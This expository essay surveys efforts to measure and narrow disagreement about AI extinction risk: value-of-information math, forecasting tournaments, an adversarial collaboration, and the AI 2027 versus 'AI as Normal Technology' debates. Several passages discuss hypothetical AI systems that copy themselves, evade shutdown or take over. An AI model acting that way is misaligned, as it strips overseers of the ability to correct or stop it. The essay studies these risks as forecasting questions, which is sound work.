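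Their report gives two examples, each about as informative as the best question found for the typical participant on that side. In the first, a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. She would lower her risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. In the second, a skeptic puts the risk at 1% and also gives an event a 20% chance. He would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by the event's probability, each person's two possible estimates average to the starting one, as they should: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25% for the concerned person, and 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1%, after rounding, for the skeptic.

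The simplest way to score such a question is by the expected absolute move, though the report uses a different measure. The concerned person has a 20% chance of moving 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving 4.7 points, so she expects to move 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points. The skeptic expects to move 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 points. The skeptic who would jump from 1% to 50% after a massacre expects to move only 0.1 points, because she thinks a massacre is very unlikely.

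By this measure almost any question looks unimportant to a skeptic, since she has so little room to move. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms instead:

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U if not C), P(U)]

KL[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. One common grade for a forecaster is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. KL[p, q] is the average improvement in that grade when she switches from q to p and p is correct. VOI is therefore how much better she expects to forecast U once she knows about C.

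The most informative question possible would tell her outright whether U will happen. Dividing a question's VOI by the VOI of that perfect question gives a percentage, which makes it possible to compare people who start far apart. With logarithms to base 10, the two examples come out like this:

| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
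| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected absolute move | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned person expects to move about eight times as many percentage points, but the skeptic expects to resolve a larger share of her uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their formula doesn't quite achieve this, since KL is still almost nine times larger for the change from 15% to 18%. Only dividing by each person's maximum ranks the change from 0.1% to 0.2% higher. Plain percentage points may be the better measure of whether a skeptic will come to support a different policy, because a person who moves from 0.1% to 0.2% will probably vote the same way.

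The arithmetic also shows when answers are careless. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 1%, gives an event a 20% chance, and says she would raise her estimate to 10% if it happened. That case alone contributes 2%, more than her whole estimate, so at least one of her three numbers is wrong. For the same reason, someone who puts the risk at one in a million can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that would raise her estimate to 0.1%.

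A conditional forecast can mislead even when the numbers are consistent. Strict government rules for AI might make a catastrophe less likely, but governments might pass them only after something frightening has happened. A person who says her estimate of the risk would rise if the rules passed may be thinking of the frightening event, and may still support the rules. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants answered this way, so a high VOI shows that an event would be informative, not that it would cause or prevent harm.

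People need help to find questions with a high value of information (VOI). McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain date and would greatly change the person's estimate of extinction risk from AI, but people still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. The team turned the ideas into 75 precise questions, had eight forecasters rate them, and compared a selection with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best interview question had about 6% of the maximum VOI, compared with about 0.3% for the best popular question. All eight raters were skeptics, so a concerned group might have ranked the questions differently.

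### Convergent and divergent cruxes

A question that would move both people might still leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore have a second measure, the value of discrimination, or VOD. They define the disagreement between two people with estimates a and b as

D = KL[a, b] + KL[b, a]

and then compare the disagreement today with the disagreement they should expect once the answer about C is in:

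VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. Its odds are the square root of the product of their odds. If VOD is positive, they should expect to disagree less, and C is a convergent crux. If it is negative, they should expect to disagree more, and C is a divergent crux.

In the report's illustration, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the probability of doom at 60% whether or not it does. Bob gives AGI only a 1% chance. He puts doom at 1% now, but would put it at 60% if AGI arrived and 0.4% if it didn't. Their disagreement, D, is now about 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived, since both would then put doom at 60%, and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. Their odds on AGI, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, combine to even odds, so w, the combined probability that it arrives, is 50%. The expected disagreement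 once they know the answer is about 0.77, so VOD, the expected reduction, is about 0.5, or some 40% of their current disagreement.

Alice would not move at all, so AGI is a convergent crux for the pair but not a double crux. Neither of them believes the 50% figure. Bob is almost certain that AGI won't arrive, so he expects the gap to widen a little, while Alice expects it to vanish. An outsider who trusts both of them equally should expect a positive VOD.

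The best convergent cruxes are events that two people consider unequally likely but would interpret the same way. In another of the report's examples, one person's forecast is 1% and the other's is 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. The first person gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

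An event that would move each side towards the other can still leave the expected gap between them unchanged. Suppose the two people in the table above are considering whether evaluators will catch an AI system trying to copy itself. This would reassure the concerned person, because the evaluators caught the system, and alarm the skeptic, because the system tried. If it happens, they end up at 6.2% and 3.37%, less than three points apart. If it doesn't, they end up more than 29 points apart. Both give the event a 20% chance, so the expected gap is 24 points, the same as today.

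Each person's possible later estimates average out to her current one, so the expected gap in percentage points can't change unless the two people disagree about how likely the event is or might swap places. On the report's logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement in this example grows by about 30%, which makes the event a divergent crux. Someone who chose it because it could bring the two sides together would most likely see them move further apart.

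The 2023 participants found both convergent and divergent cruxes. The strongest convergent crux was evidence that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, and the most divergent crux was a change of mind among leading alignment researchers.

### A test result that would settle nothing

In 2025 METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, and to ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029 because AI systems had taken over AI research. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.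 Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

The participants then considered a scenario in which AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a human about a day. This result would not significantly change either group's views. Many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027, and others doubted that the benchmark measured the right thing. One participant thought developers would train for the test, and another thought it left out novelty and open-ended planning. A question can therefore be useless because everyone already expects the answer or because the answer has little to do with the main question. An organizer should find out which, since only the second problem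 calls for a different kind of test.

A harder test narrowed the gap more. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts would go to 20.5% and the superforecasters to 18%, which cuts the gap from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do this would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. That is true if AI succeeds, but the published figures don't cover failure. If we treat each median as one person and suppose that both give success a 30% chance, failure would leave the expert at about 20% and the superforecaster at about 4%, farther apart than they began. Almost all of the change is in the superforecasters' estimates, so this is a crux for them but hardly one for the experts.

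Agreement about the speed of progress would not produce agreement about danger either. METR also asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. When asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. If 0.5% and 18% both double, for example, the difference grows from 17.5 points to 35. METR treats all of these results as suggestive because there were only 18 participants, some of whom gave estimates that differed by several orders of magnitude.

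The written explanations help show why the gap stayed open. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent an upheaval, so the two groups answered the same question while imagining different worlds. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes this as a general limit of comparing people on one list of conditional questions, because people who disagree often already see the world differently. It suggests filling in one's own probabilities for the other person's breakdown of the problem. A superforecaster could do that with an expert's path from faster research to AGI to upheaval, and look for the next crux at the step where her probability drops.

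## Persuasion tournaments and adversarial collaborations

Two people can look for a crux in an afternoon, but a skeptic may need much longer to absorb and evaluate an unfamiliar argument. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects in which it paid participants to argue for weeks or months and to keep putting numbers on their views. The second project used a method that psychologists had invented to settle their own disputes.

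### Opponents who design the test together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" for research in which scientists who disagree design experiments together. Usually they publish an article, a critical comment and a reply, and each side runs experiments that suit its own theory. Kahneman tried adversarial collaboration in a dispute with Ralph Hertwig over a well-known reasoning error. People who read about a politically active woman often say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, Kahneman and Hertwig tested whether people stop making the error when they estimate how many out of 100 such women fit each description.

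Under the rules that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, each side has to show that it can state the other's view fairly. Before anyone collects data, the two sides then agree on which results would move each of them towards the other. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules. Scientists who have been through the process recommend a written agreement, which can commit everyone to publishing the results, whichever theory they support.

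The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* called for opponents who would work towards a joint belief. Kahneman's method requires less, since opponents can follow all of its rules and still disagree at the end.

Kahneman and Hertwig could put their question to volunteers and count the answers. Researchers can't test AI risk that way, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to rely on forecasts.

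### The 2022 tournament

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people predict events months or a few years away, and the organizers reward whoever turns out to be right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this format suits existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes far too slowly and it is hard to find earlier events that can stand in for the final outcome. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, and Ezra Karger then helped run a tournament that tried to get around these problems.

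The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 forecasters were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. They then joined a mixed team, and read another team's reasons before updating their forecasts for the last time.

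According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers wanted to reward accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, whereas a debate rewards any argument that persuades the audience. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organizers also had participants predict what the other forecasters would say, and scored them on that. This gives quick feedback, but it rewards people for knowing what the group thinks, which may be wrong.

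At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction through nuclear war or disease, but the difference was larger for AI. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports minimal convergence over the whole tournament. This does not fit a rumor Robin Hanson had heard that discussion had narrowed the gap on every danger except AI.

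Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after sharing their best arguments for four months. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome won't be known soon enough to show they were wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried the other forecasters were.

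The overestimate does suggest that worried participants had mostly been talking to people like themselves. The extreme long-term forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who expects trouble only once AI far exceeds human ability should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not she fears embarrassment. The explanation also applies to superforecasters, since one who says 0.38% is as safe from correction as an expert who says 3%.

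Critics had a simpler explanation, that the participants had not engaged enough. Scott Alexander, writing about the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird, who took part, noticed that his team commented less as the months went by. Peter McCluskey, another participant, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could consider recent AI progress hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

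### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 study that Eve took part in partly to test whether these critics were right. It covered only AI, ran from April 1 to May 31, and had 22 participants. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of their 2024 report in December 2025.

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Several of the concerned participants also had good public records as short-term forecasters.

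Recruiting from the two ends of a disagreement makes it easier to study, but the results may not hold for the many people in between. It also makes persuasion less likely. The organizers wanted people who could present their side clearly, and such people have usually already heard the standard objections and kept their view.

The funder's role is another worry. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for AI safety work, financed the study. Its staff recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side, suggested some of the skeptics' reading, and supplied one of the outside experts who answered the skeptics' questions. The definition of a catastrophe "caused" by AI also depended on the judgment of a panel of the foundation's researchers. The foundation therefore had a lot of influence over which version of the case for concern the skeptics heard. However, this arrangement answered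 the complaint that the tournament had lacked good advocates, and the results did not make the funder look good, since its chosen advocates persuaded almost nobody.

The skeptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls, which lasted an hour each.

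Participants and organizers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. Everyone also estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start and at the end:

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
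| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics did not clearly move in either direction. Their median, which in a group of 11 is one person's estimate, rose while their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one whose estimate rose only because she corrected a typing error.

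Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. But three of the six credited policy responses to AI, not the discussion. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because of this change and a public statement by leading figures in the field. Of the other three, one cited a better idea of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which is not obviously a less worried position. The last gave no reason. The discussion may therefore have persuaded one or two people out of 11 to worry less. As with Gates's interviews, there was no control group to show how much of the change was due to the news.

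### Testing whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the two groups disagreed. One, the critics' explanation, was that the participants had engaged too little or did not understand each other.

Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, far longer than anyone spent in Gates's interviews or at the Harvard event. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for only 31. The skeptics also had three sessions with outside experts and a set of essays to read, while no skeptical reading list for the concerned group appears in the report. The study was therefore a good test of whether skeptics change their minds when they study the case for concern closely, and at the end the median skeptic still put the risk at about one in a thousand. It was a weaker test of how concerned people would respond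 to studying the case for doubt.

To test mutual understanding, the organizers had participants summarize their opponents' views on the calls. A final survey asked for the three best arguments on each side, and the organizers compared each group's arguments for its own position with those the other group gave for it. A skeptic with the alias Blake wrote in his opponents' voice that, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding," the skeptics had given no convincing answer to the argument about instrumental convergence.

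The lists match well. Skeptics said that many things would all have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for risk is mostly theory, and that people will probably keep AI under control. The concerned group attributed the same four points to them. But the skeptics had two more main points, that 2100 is too soon and that there is little reason to expect AI to want to harm large numbers of people. The concerned group's list includes neither, though a few individual answers touch on them. These omissions are serious because the organizers later named timing and dangerous goals as two main sources of the disagreement.

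The skeptics reproduced most of the concerned group's case, including fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure to be careless. They left out the claim at the top of that group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

The organizers knew which side had written each summary when they judged the resemblance. They could have run an ideological Turing test, mixing genuine and imitation arguments and asking each group to pick out its own. They also did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it had not. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were not.

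The executive summary calls this "moderate evidence" against the critics' explanation, while the report's conclusion calls it strong. "Moderate" seems right, because the participants understood each other well enough to rule out simple ignorance of the arguments, but someone can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why they convince the opponent.

### What 2030 could settle

Another hypothesis was that the groups disagreed about what would happen in the next few years. If so, they could find out who was right by 2030. The organizers tested this hypothesis with conditional forecasts on the possible cruxes.

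The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic 1%. This question would reduce disagreement more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

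Even this question would settle little. The organizers illustrate its effect with Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, who were the middle pair when they ranked all 121 by how much the answer would help:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

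Blake put the chance that evaluators would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Their compromise is about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5. They seem to have applied the 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic measure to the gap in percentage points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. Either way, the best question they found would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

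The gap shrinks only if evaluators find nothing, because Yael then becomes less worried. If they find the abilities, Blake barely reacts and the two end up farther apart. The median skeptic would react more than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but would still be far from the concerned group. Some concerned participants thought such a finding would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem.

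A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study could not tell how hard it would be for an AI to meet the test. The AI might only need to rent servers from several cloud companies, so that other copies keep running when someone deletes one. Or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. Two people could give very different odds because they interpreted the test differently.

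The median person in either group expected to learn nothing from the answers to six questions, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI models. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would stay the same. The median skeptic would go up to 1% if the typical superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The organizers think that participants would assume people they trust had seen important new evidence, and were not just following the crowd.

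These conditional forecasts are not very reliable, and may be a poor guide to how people will react if the events happen. In one question, participants imagined that AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe in that scenario at 37%. When they had an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to hardly change their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates that same spring because governments had begun to pay attention.

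### Similar totals over a thousand years

A third hypothesis, for which the evidence is stronger, is that the groups agree about the near future but expect AI to develop differently in the long run. But both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

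At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a broader group of bad outcomes. It included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10, when AI was to blame. The medians were as follows:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
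| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of at least one such outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is the median of a different set of answers.) The concerned group placed most of the risk in this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium.

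This is less agreement than it seems. Of two people who both say 35%, one may be thinking of everyone dying in 2060 and the other of a miserable society in 2800. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and people who have no idea tend to avoid very high and very low numbers. But the result shows that these skeptics took AI seriously as a danger. One said he regarded a 1% risk as high. Another thought the right policy was the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%.

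The groups disagreed much more about what AI might do by itself, which is the subject of premises 3 and 4, than about what people might do with it. The concerned group's median probability that people would use AI to wipe out humanity by 2100 was 0.5%, and the skeptics' was 0.03%. For an AI intentionally doing so by itself, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large fall in well-being.

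They also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned median was 2045 and the skeptic median was 2450. Three skeptics said never. Since most skeptics expected powerful AI this century, the organizers asked them why displacement would take so much longer. The skeptics answered that some important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would master physical work more slowly than mental work. They also said society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

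In a separate comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader objected that the question about AI displacing humans as the main force covers several different outcomes. People might follow the advice of AI systems that represent them well, gradually merge with AI, or choose trustworthy AI successors. It is unclear whether these cases count as displacement, so some of the 405 years between the two medians may come from different readings of the question. The reader also disliked the focus on extinction, which they thought was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The complaint is reasonable because the study's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a takeover that leaves many people alive but powerless. But a broader definition would not have closed the gap. When the organizers asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity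 within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

Participants disagreed about how likely very fast economic growth was and about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. When they supposed that such growth had happened, ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as proof that people could control very powerful AI, and others as proof that such AI existed. Both skeptics and concerned participants were divided between these views.

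### Which outcome is the default

The last hypothesis was that the two groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that when more intelligent species arrived, especially humans, they often wiped out less intelligent ones. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

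Teshi, a concerned participant, explained how the estimate depends on the question people start from. Skeptics ask what has to happen for humanity to go extinct, while concerned people ask what has to happen for it to survive. Suppose four steps each have a 50% chance, given the ones before. The risk of extinction is about 6% if all four are necessary for extinction, and about 94% if all four are necessary for survival. Two people can therefore be equally unsure about every step and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what happens when a step fails. The skeptics left this argument out when they summarized the concerned group's case.

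The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Blake said on a call that theory usually fails when it meets reality, unless it has a solid basis in something like mathematics. Wesley, a concerned participant, replied to such doubts in the final survey that the case was not convoluted at all. Wesley argued that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, that they are making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

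Some evidence points to a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. In the 2022 tournament, experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every extinction risk, and in 2023 each group cared much more about the opinions of its own kind. But "worldview" is partly a name for whatever the other hypotheses don't explain, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure it directly. They noticed that skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, and wondered whether personality played a part. However, the skeptics were mostly superforecasters, who may be more used to such projects. Testing the hypothesis properly would require asking the same people about an unrelated dispute, such as the risks of a new medical technology, to see whether they divided in the same way.

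### Scientists who have tried it

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted scholars who had taken part in 18 adversarial collaborations in other fields, mostly psychology and economics. They heard from 29 scholars on 13 projects. About 34% of them said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that beliefs had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that each theory had evolved a bit.

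These figures probably make the method look better than it is. All 29 respondents had finished or nearly finished their project, and nobody who had given up replied. They also described their own change of mind from memory. Five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough, but none said the results had favored the opponent. Isch and colleagues suggest that the losers may not have replied, that the results may have been mixed, or that people may have interpreted them in their own favor. Two of the three researchers, Tetlock and Cory Clark, also promote the method, and Tetlock worked on both of the AI projects.

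The participants in the 2023 AI study seem no more stubborn than these scientists. Fifteen of the 22 changed their estimates, not counting the typing error, though mostly by small amounts and often for reasons unrelated to the discussion. A scientist whose views had changed that little might well have told Isch and colleagues that it was complicated.

The scientists had an advantage, however, because they could collect new data. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes opponents who disagreed about whether conservatives, political extremists or neither group are worse at updating their beliefs on evidence. They registered their plans in advance and ran two studies with 6,181 people in total. According to their subtitle, the answer depends on the question. An arbiter of several such projects told Isch and colleagues that both sides usually turn out to have exaggerated.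 Opponents can accept a result like that without much embarrassment. Parts of the AI dispute could end the same way if AI systems turn out to seek power after some kinds of training but not others. The main question doesn't allow such a compromise, because AI either will or won't cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Even a joint experiment can end up testing something that none of the competing theories really depends on. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration among theories of consciousness, explains that this can happen because researchers have to find tests on which every theory makes a prediction. The AI study had the same problem with economic growth of 4%, which everyone could forecast but from which most of them could learn nothing about the risk.

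Of the 29 scholars, 27 would take part in another adversarial collaboration, though nine of them only under the right conditions. Most remembered little or no conflict. They advised others to choose opponents who are curious and can admit mistakes, to write down every prediction, and to find an arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter analyzed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she could not favor anyone. The scholars also recommended bringing in junior researchers, who have less invested in a theory.

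Isch and colleagues suggest that when a theory's main proponents won't take part, organizers could invite less committed people who have worked with them. This might also help with AI risk. The 2023 organizers passed over people who put the risk at 2% or 5% in favor of the two extremes, but a new study could include them. They might be easier to persuade, and if they changed their estimates, their reasons would show which arguments work on people who haven't yet taken a side.

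## Workshops and joint statements by opponents

The organizers of the 2023 study had to infer from forecasts and survey answers where the two groups agreed. Opponents can also write down the points they agree on themselves. Someone who knows both sides drafts a list of claims, and everyone edits it. If one person won't sign a claim, the group removes it or attaches a reservation. People from both sides sign the final text, so a legislator can use it without first deciding who is right about everything else.

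Every signatory to a joint statement can veto its wording, and the easiest way to save a disputed sentence is to weaken it by changing "will" to "may", adding a condition, or defining a term in a way both sides accept. It is therefore worth checking whether each claim rules out anything a signatory might have believed, and whether it gives anyone a reason to act.

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" give rival accounts of AI's future. The two teams argued in public for months before publishing a joint statement in November 2025, so readers can see what the statement added.

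### Two accounts from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a system that codes better than any human. These copies help to build automated researchers, which build better researchers, and by the end of the year AI outperforms people at every task. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not expect events to follow the script. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but thought that it would more probably arrive in some later year. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*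 (2026) that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks later, by coincidence. They divide a technology's path into four stages. Somebody invents a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations, laws and habits adapt. The speed of each stage is limited and the last is the slowest, so they expect the transformation to take decades even if laboratories advance quickly. They also expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. In the original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call their view a description of AI today, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat it. They want policymakers to make society resilient to surprises, and they oppose nonproliferation,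 meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands.

### Debates and rebuttals

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already met on a podcast, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), whose hosts wanted to find common ground. After April 2025 the two teams met repeatedly. Lifland debated Kapoor on May 6 at an event organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, both wanted companies to be more open about what their models can do, and governments to prepare for shocks such as job losses. But Kapoor expected people to still have work monitoring AI systems, while Lifland thought AI would soon take over the monitoring too.

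In June 2025, Narayanan and Kokotajlo debated on Bankless (*Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?*). Narayanan said the world in 2027 would look more or less as it did in 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI advances inside the AI companies during 2027, and the economy changes only in 2028. So for more than two years after the debate, people outside those companies would see much the same world whichever of them was right.

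They did find a crux in how careful companies will be. Narayanan expected legal liability to hold them back. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information, a court made the airline pay for the loss. Kokotajlo agreed that most companies are careful now, but he expected that once AI could run factories, leaders afraid of losing to China would override people who urged caution. He also said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away. Narayanan said that if progress in AI's abilities sped up massively and research on controlling it didn't, "we're in a bad place".

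The written exchange went less well. In the summer, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responded on behalf of the *AI 2027* team, attacking six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It identified self-improving AI as the main disagreement and noted that Narayanan and Kapoor treated it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September that the response, which they attributed to Scott Alexander, mostly talked past them. They declined to answer point by point because they would probably talk past him too.

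One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples was their prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. The rebuttal argued that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be at the limit of what is possible, and that better methods have kept raising the human record since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was their own point, since human ability depends on tools, including AI, and better AI will often improve human forecasters too. Both sides accept that tools help people forecast, but they disagree about whether people with tools will keep up with AI working alone. Neither text gives much evidence on that.

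Narayanan and Kapoor preferred moderated conversations and had held eight to ten of them in the past year. People can ask stupid questions in these conversations if the recording will be edited before publication. The AI Futures Project criticized the two men but called them "75% allies and only 25% opponents".

### The July workshop

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed-door workshop in July 2025 on how far AI companies could automate their own research. Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor, and computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. Over two days they looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed but found none, which surprised them all.

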